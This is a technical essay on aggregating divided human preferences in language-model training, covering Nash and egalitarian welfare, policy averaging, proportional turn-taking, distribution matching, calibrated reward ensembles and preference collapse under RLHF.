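*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines the Nash welfare of a single response as the average logarithm of people's utilities. Response A gives group 2 a utility of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so C scores higher than A even if C gives everyone a utility barely above zero.

A developer could replace the zeros with a small number such as 0.01. With a 70% majority, A's Nash score is then 1^0.7 × 0.01^0.3, or about 0.25. C's score is t, its value to each group, so C wins when t exceeds about 0.25. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 lowers this threshold to about 0.13, and replacing them with 0.1 raises it to about 0.50. A constant that the developer may have added only to prevent a computational error therefore determines how poor a compromise can be and still win.

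At t = 0.3, with the zeros set to 0.01, the model gives C every time and both groups get 0.3. Compared with random dictatorship, which would give the minority about 0.3 and the majority about 0.7, the majority loses more than half its utility and the minority gains nothing. If each group's utility is averaged over all responses first, Nash welfare recommends C every time only once C is worth 0.7.

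### What group-fair training methods optimize

Several training methods average each group's reward over all responses before comparing groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximizes the expected reward of the worst-off group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Its algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, updates the policy to raise the lowest average, and repeats. In the example with equal groups and t = 0.4, a model that gave A 60% of the time would learn to give B more often, until group 1 had the lower average. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the model should end up near an even mixture.

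They tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with three pairs of groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. On 50 test prompts, the second group in each pair preferred the new model's responses to the original model's 56% to 60% of the time. With ordinary training, on data that included ten times as many people from the first group, that figure was only 45% to 46%. The first group's results were about the same with both methods.

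These averages don't show whether the model favored different groups in different responses or compromised within each one. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, so the model could satisfy both groups with a single response.

Although egalitarian welfare ignores group size, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that this method served a minority worse as its share of the population shrank. The likely reason is that it had less data on what the minority wanted.

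*MPO* (2025) relates the egalitarian objective to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The lowest expected reward of any group equals the smallest possible weighted average of the groups' expected rewards, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group. But fixed weights wouldn't be enough to find the fair mixture. At t = 0.4, with equal weights, the average reward is the same for always giving A, always giving B and every mixture of the two. The algorithm approaches an even mixture only because it keeps shifting weight to whichever group is worse off.

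Zhong and colleagues also average before applying the Nash or egalitarian formula and, like Chakraborty and colleagues, they average over prompts as well as responses. Their policies give a fixed response to each prompt but can still favour different groups on different prompts. A model could argue for car-free streets whenever a question mentions pollution and against them whenever it mentions parking. It could also side with group 1 on every question about streets and with group 2 on every question about taxes. The averages would look balanced, but anyone who asked about streets would always get an answer that favoured group 1.

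*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) begins with a formula that combines several rewards for each response, then switches to expected rewards. Xiong and Singh define a target set of acceptable combinations of expected rewards and train the policy to bring its own expected rewards closer to that set. Each step needs only a weighted sum of rewards, which is easier to optimize than the original formula. They describe the method of Zhong and colleagues as combining rewards response by response, but the current version of Zhong and colleagues' paper averages each reward over responses before combining them.

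Other methods apply the formula before averaging. DeepMind's 2022 consensus system, for instance, scored each draft separately. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a Nash-inspired logarithm of each group's reward before averaging. The method is meant to keep facts equally accurate when a model adapts its style to different social groups, so the groups don't have to share a response. *GTAlign* (2025) takes the square root of the user's welfare multiplied by the model's, and doesn't deal with groups of users. A developer who wants a method that can mix fairly therefore has to check what it averages, not just whether it uses Nash welfare.

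### Averaging the groups' models

A developer can also train a separate model for each group and average them. The result depends on the kind of average. Suppose two equal groups have models with these probabilities.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's model | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Group 2's model | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| Arithmetic average | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Geometric average | 29% | 29% | 42% |

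The arithmetic average is like tossing a coin to choose which model responds, so it resembles random dictatorship. The geometric average multiplies the two models' probabilities for each response, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, A and B each get √(0.80 × 0.02), or about 0.13, and C gets 0.18.

The geometric average gives each group something close to a veto. If group 2's model gave A a 0.01% chance instead of 2%, and gave B the difference, A's probability under the geometric average would fall from 29% to about 3%. Under the arithmetic average, it would fall only from 41% to 40%.

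Standard training on averaged rewards produces the geometric form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy π usually maximizes

Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this training. The KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

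To maximize the objective, let π*(y) = π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Now let group i have reward rᵢ, weight wᵢ and its own best policy πᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. If the developer trains one model on the average reward Σ wᵢrᵢ, with the same reference and penalty, then

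π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β) = Π [π_ref(y)exp(rᵢ(y)/β)]^wᵢ ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ.

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The result is the weighted geometric average of the groups' policies. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that training with this penalty is a form of logarithmic opinion pooling, an established way to combine probability distributions.

C's larger share helps both groups if t is above 1/2, the same threshold as before, and hurts both if t is below 1/2. If the reference policy gave the three responses equal probability, t for the models in the table would be log 9/log 40, or about 0.6. The geometric average would then give each group about 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the arithmetic average.

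Xiong and Singh credit the geometric formula to *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024). It lets a developer combine existing models as the text is generated, without retraining when the weights change. But the formula depends on the KL penalty. The 2024 paper proves that with some other penalties, any method of combining the models can fall short of another policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

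GRPO, a popular training algorithm used for DeepSeek's reasoning models, also departs from the geometric average. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two responses per prompt, only the order of the rewards matters. If A's average reward were 0.50, training would push the model from A to C just as hard whether C's were 0.51 or 0.90.

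### Who experiences the average

A good average matters more to a person who gets many responses than to one who gets a single response. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging before computing utility if a user's utility comes from many runs of a policy, and after if it comes from a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that trades a better chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average across patients.

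Chatbot users differ in how often they ask disputed questions. If a model gives one side's response with probability p, independently each time, that side's share of the k responses a user sees has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). Suppose 30% of residents oppose car-free streets and the model uses random dictatorship. An opponent can expect the following.

| Responses seen | Average share on their side | Standard deviation | Chance that none is on their side |
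|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46 points | 70% |
| 10 | 30% | 14 points | 2.8% |
| 100 | 30% | 5 points | Almost zero |

Over a million responses, the standard deviation is only 0.05 percentage points, so the developer would see almost exactly the intended proportions. Yet 70% of the opponents who asked once would have read only the case for expansion.

Even frequent users may get fewer independent draws than the table assumes. A model's earlier replies in a conversation become part of its input, and its later replies tend to be consistent with them, so a long discussion may amount to one draw. Draws on different subjects may not offset one another either. Someone who gets a hostile response about abortion may not feel that a friendly one about street plans makes up for it.

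Fairness could be judged over a single reply, a conversation or everything a user reads in a year. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) similarly distinguishes between applying a utility formula to an average outcome, to a whole sequence of steps and to each step.

Per-response formulas can also mean different things. Egalitarian welfare gives A a score of zero because group 2 dislikes it, even if its only reader belongs to group 1. That makes sense for a public statement or a committee's shared document, but less so for a private reply. The average logarithm, when averaged over all draws, equals the average over individual readers of the logarithm of what each one got. It therefore counts inequality between two opponents of car-free streets when one draws B and the other draws A.

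The overall average matters to people who care what others read, even if they ask only once themselves. The opponents may want their arguments to reach the public, and a model that gives B in 30% of a million responses presents those arguments 300,000 times. A random mixture can therefore give a movement its share of influence while serving many of its members badly.

Users can also ask for another response. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* considers sets of responses in which each person's utility comes from the response they like best. Showing A and B side by side would then give both groups a utility of 1, as long as neither minds seeing the other side's response. Someone who has to request responses one at a time gets the same benefit only if they keep asking and the one they prefer comes up.

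### Taking turns instead of drawing at random

A model can divide its responses fairly without leaving the proportions to chance. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes voting rules that keep track of past decisions. One of these, Phragmén's rule from the 1890s, favours options that are popular with people who have won few of the earlier decisions. If 30% of voters like at least one option in common in every round, the rule satisfies them in at least 30% of the rounds.

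Suppose seven residents like A and three like B. One version of the rule gives each response a load of one unit, splits it equally among the people who like that response, and chooses the response that keeps the highest individual total as low as possible. A goes first because it adds 1/7 to each supporter's total, while B would add 1/3. After two As, a third would bring the total for each supporter of A to 3/7, so B goes next, bringing the total for each supporter of B to 1/3. Over ten rounds, the sequence is A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A, A, B, with a tie in the ninth round.

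The minority gets exactly three of the ten responses. With ten random draws, it would get exactly three only 27% of the time.

However, if the developer started this sequence afresh for each user, everyone who asked once would get A. Running one sequence for all users would avoid that, but a user who asked ten times would get whichever responses came up when they asked. If the sequence repeats, starting each user at a random point in it solves both problems. Each response then has a 30% chance of being B, and any ten in a row for the same user contain exactly three Bs. Barak and Talgam-Cohen describe research on fair division with the similar aim of combining exact fairness in expectation with approximate fairness in the actual result.

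The order of averaging explains why taking turns can work better than choosing at random. Suppose two equal groups both read two responses, and the developer applies Nash welfare to their total utilities. A followed by B gives each group 1, and two Cs give each group 2t. If a coin toss chooses between A and B for each response, half the time both responses favor the same group and the other gets nothing. Taking turns is the best policy if t is below 1/2. One fixed sequence is still optimal, as the earlier proof requires, but it can contain both A and B.

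The best response may then depend on earlier ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the first goal a head start of two points in their example, the best action changed from the compromise to the one that favoured the second goal. A chatbot would need a record of earlier responses to adjust its choices in this way.

Peters suggests taking turns across training prompts too. If 60% of labelers dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, separate votes on each prompt always reject emojis. A proportional rule would recommend emojis on about 40% of prompts. This requires data that link each labeler's judgments across prompts, and Peters warns that the proportions might still disappear when developers fit the reward model or use it to train the language model.

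Peters also imagines several models voting on each token of a response, with some votes weighted more than others. The camps would then take turns within a response, but larger camps could overrule a small camp's model in mid-sentence. Because each model's votes depend on the text so far, a model that had lost many votes might also stop favoring its camp's view.

### Whether a fair chance is enough

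Economists and philosophers argued about this choice long before language models existed. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of people's utilities if society's choices between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and respect unanimous preferences. One of the axioms implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

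Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example of two people. One policy gives the first person 1 and the second person 0. The other tosses a coin to decide who gets the 1. The two outcomes seem equally good from an impartial point of view, so Harsanyi's conditions imply that the policies are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, so he rejected the axiom for social decisions.

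Harsanyi replied that people should meet at least as high a standard of rationality when deciding for others as when deciding for themselves. The coin toss still leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. A defender of Harsanyi can add that if people value having had a chance, their utilities should include that value.

If a welfare formula is averse to inequality, each order of averaging violates one of Harsanyi's conditions. W(E[u]) can rank a coin toss between two equally good outcomes above either one, as Diamond did. E[W(u)] never does this, but it can rank options against a unanimous preference, as it did when C came first at t = 0.4. Utilitarian welfare meets both conditions but can leave a minority with nothing.

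John Broome's 1990 account of fairness gives lotteries a smaller role. Broome distinguishes claims, which are owed to a person, from other reasons to give someone a benefit. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, no decision can satisfy both claims, but a lottery can give the patients equal chances. Equal chances are a partial substitute for equal satisfaction, and some unfairness remains because only one patient gets the kidney.

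Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that democracies usually demand equal treatment after the fact. Everyone is subject to the same laws, rather than having the same chance of being subject to different ones. Still, Americans have accepted lotteries for jury service, tax audits, green cards and, during the Vietnam War, the military draft. In each case, the government needed or had places for only some people.

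A chatbot rarely faces that kind of scarcity. It can give every user a response that covers both sides, and doing so for one user takes nothing away from another. On Broome's view, a lottery between A and B would therefore need a special justification, such as a format with room for only one answer, or a compromise so poor that both groups would prefer the lottery.

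## Which distribution a fair mixture should follow

A developer who decides a model should vary its responses still has to choose the proportions. The obvious choice is to match the population. If 70% of residents want more car-free streets, the model argues for more car-free streets 70% of the time. Distributional pluralism sets this kind of target. If each resident's answer is their favourite response, matching the answers gives the same lottery as random dictatorship.

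Matching ignores what people would accept besides their favourite. With a 70% majority, it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, whatever t is, and it never produces C, because C is nobody's favourite. At t = 0.8, the majority gets 0.7 and the minority gets 0.3 from this mixture, though both would get 0.8 if the model always gave C.

The answer someone gives can also differ from the answer they want to receive. A supporter of car-free streets will tell a pollster that the city should expand them, but may want a chatbot to present both sides. An opinion poll doesn't measure that second preference.

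### When matching maximizes Nash welfare

Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, review a result that explains the difference using prices. In this setup, everyone has the same budget, and each person faces their own price for having the model give each response. For any response in the lottery, the prices add up to 1 across the population. A lottery is a *Lindahl equilibrium* if everyone would choose to spend their budget on it at these prices. These lotteries are exactly the ones that maximize Nash welfare.

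At t = 0.8, the majority has a combined budget of 0.7 and the minority has 0.3, which is exactly what each would pay to have C every time. Having A every time would cost the majority 0.875, so its budget would buy A only 80% of the time, which is no better for the majority than having C every time. Under matching, each group pays the full price of 1 for its own favourite, and the groups can't split the cost of a response they both like.

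If neither group gets anything from the other's favourite, matching maximizes Nash welfare as long as t is at most 1/2. Matching and maximizing Nash welfare can differ even without a compromise. Suppose each group gets 0.2 from the other's favourite, perhaps because it contains some useful facts. Maximizing Nash welfare then means giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the other's favourite is worth about 0.43 or more, it means giving A every time. Matching gives A 70% of the time and B 30% in both cases.

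This case favours matching. Under the other rule, the minority loses some or all of its share because it benefits somewhat from the majority's response. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal say in the decision could reasonably object to that. The procedural core in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* is based on this idea of an equal say. With two equal groups, both rules give an even split, so the problem disappears.

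In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions. They found that the Nash Lottery produced about 80% as much randomness, measured by entropy, as drawing a ballot at random. They suggest that a parliament could even use the Nash Lottery to allocate its seats, based on voters' ratings of all the parties. Ordinary proportional representation, like matching, counts only first choices.

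### Estimating shares from comparisons

Matching is still a large change from standard training. When two responses are nearly tied, reward maximization and Nash learning both always give the slightly more popular one, so a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two requirements to prevent this.

Let wₖ be the share of people whose favourite is response k, and πₖ the probability that the model gives it. *Population-proportional alignment* requires πₖ ≥ αwₖ for every response, where α is above zero and may depend on the population's preferences. At α = 1 the model matches the shares exactly, and at α = 0.5 every favourite gets at least half its share. *Population-bounded manipulability* means that a group can't raise the probability of its favourite above γ₁wₖ + γ₂ by misreporting its preferences, where γ₁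 is positive and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that includes the whole population could then get its favourite every time.

Random dictatorship fully meets both requirements, but it requires knowledge of people's favourites, which can't be recovered from pooled comparisons. An example from Kim and colleagues, adapted here to the car-free streets, involves two cities.

- In the first, two thirds of residents rank the responses A, C, B, and one third rank them B, C, A.
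- In the second, one third rank them A, C, B, one third C, A, B, and one third B, A, C.

In both cities, two thirds of residents prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer C to B. Yet C is nobody's favourite in the first city and a third of the residents' favourite in the second. An algorithm that receives only these percentages must produce the same mixture for both cities, so it can't match the shares of favourites in both. Asking people for their favourites would solve the problem, but most preference datasets contain only comparisons.

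Kim and colleagues work with upper limits instead. Anyone whose favourite is k prefers it to every rival, so wₖ can't be larger than the share of people who prefer k to its strongest rival. Call that limit uₖ. The algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

πₖ = uₖ / Σ uⱼ.

In both cities the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the model gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. Every favourite gets at least 1/Σuⱼ of its share, or 75% here. With only two responses, the limits add up to 1 and the algorithm matches the shares exactly.

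The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. If people split 50–50 on every pair of ten responses, the algorithm gives each response 10% of the time, but half the people may share a favourite that the other half rank last. That favourite then gets only a fifth of its 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the share in every population, where M is the number of responses. Their guarantee against manipulation is also loose in the worst case, where a group with 30% of the population could raise its favourite's probability to as much as 65%.

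In the first city, C gets 25% because the comparisons don't rule out that some people favour it. It would get the same 25% whether t were 0.1 or 0.9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of proportionality covers only top choices, and they leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

### Proportional shares or the majority's choice

If one response beats every other by majority vote (the *Condorcet winner*), the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose always gives that response. No rule can do this and also satisfy population-proportional alignment, which requires sometimes giving response B even when 51% of people prefer response A.

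Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point in between by making each probability proportional to uₖ exp(βuₖ). In the two cities, the model gives A 50% of the time when β = 0 and about 84% of the time when β = 5. As β grows, the probability of giving A, the Condorcet winner, approaches 100%.

They first tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A policy's win rate was how often people would prefer its recommendation to a film picked uniformly at random. Reward training and Nash learning had win rates of 78% and 77%, but α was zero for both. The proportional algorithm at β = 0 had a win rate of 60% and an α of 0.49. Raising β eventually brought the win rate to 78% and α to zero.

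They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three tasks with simulated preferences. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, an 80% group and a 20% group wanted different kinds of response. One of these tasks contrasted responses suited to a schoolchild with responses suited to a PhD student, and the other contrasted friendly responses with unfriendly ones. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. Win rates here are against the original model.

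| Task | Win rate, proportional (β = 0) | Win rate, DPO | α, proportional (β = 0) | α, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The algorithm improved proportionality on every task, but an α of 0.14 means one of the two groups received only about a seventh of its proportional share. With two kinds of response, the formula would match the shares exactly, so the gap comes from the training or the measurement. Kim and colleagues point to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the responses, and they describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

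### Reward models that disagree as often as people do

Another approach is to match how people split between each pair of responses. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses to a prompt, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, reward models with 70% of the weight should score A higher. This requires no information about who made each comparison or which group they belong to.

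No efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and perfect data on every pair. But approximate calibration needs few reward models. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of size proportional to 1/ε can keep the average squared error at or below ε.

The arithmetic resembles that of an opinion poll. If a pollster draws k people at random, the share of them who prefer A to B has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five people are therefore enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The number of people needed doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts.

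In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the fractions of annotators who chose each response, then train each subsequent model on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights each time. They use four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
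| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The raters were people in three of the datasets and scoring models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. On all four, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible single deterministic reward model, which sides with the majority on every pair. Improvement levelled off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another, though they differed less on Reddit TL;DR.

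The single reward model is a weak baseline when people are closely divided, because it can only represent a split as 100–0. On a pair that splits 63–37, its squared error is 0.37², or about 0.14. Predicting 50–50 for every pair would give an error of 0.13², or about 0.02. The single reward model has the lower error only when the majority is larger than 75%, so the result for Reddit TL;DR is the most impressive of the four.

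Calibration on pairs doesn't determine how often the model should give each response. In the first of the two cities above, two reward models that match the residents' rankings, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, are perfectly calibrated. Three equally weighted reward models that match the second city's rankings are also perfectly calibrated there, because both cities produce the same pairwise comparisons. If the system picks a reward model at random according to the weights and gives that model's top response, it never gives C with the first ensemble but gives it a third of the time with the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require richer data, such as people's choices of the best response from a larger set.

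They describe three ways to use an ensemble after training a separate language model for each reward model.

- **Balanced:** The system asks every language model for a response, then either shows the user the whole set or merges it into one consensus statement.
- **Steerable:** It selects the language model that best fits a preference the user has stated.
- **Distributional:** It draws one language model at random, according to the weights, and returns its response.

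The same ensemble can therefore produce either a mixture or a compromise. Halpern and colleagues consider random draws especially valuable for creative work and recommendations, where variety helps. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer, or a refusal when necessary, is often safer, but they add that neutral answers can hide a biased framing and that too many refusals make a system less useful. They say they are not trying to make the model mirror the population.

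### Common opinions that are harmful

A model that matches the distribution of people's views also repeats their mistakes. If 30% of people believed that antibiotics cure colds, the model would say so in 30% of its responses on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and suggest restricting the mixture to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. The developer would remove the unreasonable answers and let the model mix the rest.

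Popularity can't be the only test of what is reasonable, because a widespread harmful opinion would pass it. Sorensen and colleagues also allow restrictions for safety and other reasons, which would have to exclude such an opinion. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population worsens calibration by at most a limited amount. But this removes unusual opinions, including harmless ones, and keeps harmful opinions that most people share.

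The developer also has to reassign the share of any answer it removes. Suppose four answers are the favourites of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of people, and the developer removes the last one. Scaling up the others in proportion gives about 56%, 28% and 17%. If everyone who lost their favourite would choose the third answer next, random dictatorship over the remaining answers gives 50%, 25% and 25%. So once some answers are excluded, the developer needs to know people's second choices even to match the distribution of their preferences.

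Harm also weakens a group's claim to a share of the responses. Cookson and colleagues argue that the usual definition of the core makes no sense when every option imposes costs, because whatever a coalition chooses also harms people outside it. Similarly, if 30% of people believe antibiotics treat colds, giving that view 30% of a public chatbot's responses would mislead everyone who receives one.

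### Whose opinions to match

Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. Suppose 70% of a city's residents support more car-free streets, but only 40% of people in the wider region do, because many of them drive into the city. The model would argue for more car-free streets 70% of the time if the developer chose the city's population, and 40% of the time if the developer chose the region's. Developers already make this kind of choice in standard training, where, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, the pool of labelers determines how much weight each person gets.

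The choice of population matters less when there is a good compromise. At t = 0.8, maximizing Nash welfare means choosing C every time for the city, the region, and any other population in which neither side exceeds 80%. Under matching, the shares change whenever the population does.

Matching the overall figure can also hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal groups where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose answer A. A model that adjusts its answers to each group could reverse these rates, giving A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall rate would still be the correct 50%.

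Checking smaller groups requires more data. If 70% of 400 survey respondents support the expansion, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a subgroup of 25. Wu and Bodhwani add that question wording, answer order and survey date also affect the figures, so a model can match a survey closely without matching the population.

Some systems use a separate model for each community and weight it by the community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Wu and Bodhwani note that giving the models equal weight has a different problem, because splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

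### Questions nobody has polled

Surveys cover a tiny part of what people ask chatbots, and Sorensen and colleagues note that many open-ended questions may have no frequency data. No survey shows, for example, how many people would advise someone to confront a sister about an unpaid loan.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a way to estimate opinion distributions without survey answers to train on. It uses population statistics, such as how many older people live in a country, to weight each demographic group. These statistics don't include what people think, so a language model supplies each group's perspective. The tests used questions from existing international surveys, so the estimates can be checked, but the results are weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that no survey has asked.

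Free text also makes it unclear what counts as one answer. If people answered in their own words, few responses would be identical, so a developer would have to sort them into positions before calculating each position's share. For example, "Expand with exemptions" might count as support for the expansion or as a position of its own.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm is sensitive to this choice. Suppose the list contains ten rewordings of A and one version of B, with 70% of residents preferring any version of A to B and residents evenly split between any two rewordings. Each rewording then has a limit of 0.5, and B has a limit of 0.3. The limits add up to 5.3, so the model gives B about 6% of the time instead of 30%. To avoid this, the developer would have to group the rewordings first, but a bad grouping could distort the minority's share just as badly.

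### From describing a population to advising someone

Sorensen and colleagues called distributional pluralism crucial for a different use. Researchers want models that can stand in for a population, for instance to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. Matching is the right goal for that purpose. A simulated city whose residents all gave response C would be a bad simulation, even if every real resident liked C.

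*Demographic Pluralism* extends the case to policy design, public communication and health guidance, where it is often useful for a model to reflect the spread of opinion. But a model can describe that spread in a single response. If about 70% of residents support car-free streets, an official who asks what residents think needs to be told that figure. A response drawn at random from the two sides would give the official one side's argument without showing how many people agree with it.

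Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. The fact that 70% of residents support the expansion doesn't imply that a resident who asks for advice should have a 70% chance of hearing the case for it. Choosing that chance requires a principle, such as equal influence for each person. Nash welfare or protection of the worst-off group would lead to a different policy, even with the same survey results.

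Matching has the practical advantage of needing only people's first choices, whereas Nash welfare also requires an estimate of t, which can be wrong. If a developer believes that t is 0.8 when it is really 0.4, the model will always give C, and both groups will get 0.4. Matching would have given the majority 0.7 and the minority 0.3. If the developer makes the opposite mistake and mixes A and B when t is really 0.8, the majority loses 0.1 and the minority loses 0.5. So when nobody has measured how much people like the compromise, the majority risks more if the model always gives C, and the minority risks more under matching.

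## Whether models can produce the mixture they are meant to

A developer can choose a 70–30 mixture and still get a model that gives the same response every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It output A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it output B instead, so the instruction did affect its output. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

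If a chatbot did this when asked about car-free streets, none of its responses would give the opponents' view, although 30% should, and nobody would notice without comparing many responses to the same question.

### How reward training amplifies a majority

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually fit rewards to people's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the share of people who prefer A to B is p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Rearranging gives

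r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)),

so the gap in rewards records the size of the majority.

With a penalty of strength β pulling the policy toward the reference policy, the best policy, as derived earlier, is proportional to π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β). Dividing A's probability by B's gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the first factor is 1 and the odds are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If 60% of people prefer A, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. At β = 1 the odds are also 1.5, so the model gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

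| Share who prefer A | A's frequency at β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

*Preference collapse* occurs when a model produces the majority's response at a rate higher than the majority's actual share. The term comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to the extreme case where the model virtually ignores the minority.

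Two results that seem to conflict are both cases of the formula. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled training matches following a random labeler, which is the case where β = 1 and the reference policy is even. Xiao and colleagues prove that a model trained to maximize reward with no penalty always gives the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it. This is the limit as β approaches zero. So whether this kind of training preserves a mixture depends on β, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

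Even with β = 1, the trained model won't match people's preferences if the reference policy favors one side. Suppose the reference policy gives B four times as often as A. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds of A to B are 1.5/4, and the trained model gives A only 27% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every added token. But these figures compare individual texts, while fairness to the groups depends on the total probability of all the texts that take each side, which may be less lopsided.

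*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, provided the reference policy does, and describes this as preventing collapse, although a 98–2 split would also meet that condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not replace. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that an outcome earns less as it becomes more common. The frequencies then settle in proportion to the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 would produce a 70–30 mixture.

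### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy, *preference matching*. They want the policy to satisfy π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y′)), which for two responses gives A with probability p. To achieve this, they add a bonus R(π(y)) to each response's reward and work out the form it must take.

At the best policy, adding a little probability to any response must change the objective by the same amount, so r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) must be constant. Matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant. R(π) + πR′(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant, which R(π) = −log π satisfies. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy. The bonus is larger for rarer responses and has the same effect as setting β = 1 with a uniform reference policy.

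This works badly on real text because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and gibberish also gets the bonus. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore restricted the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

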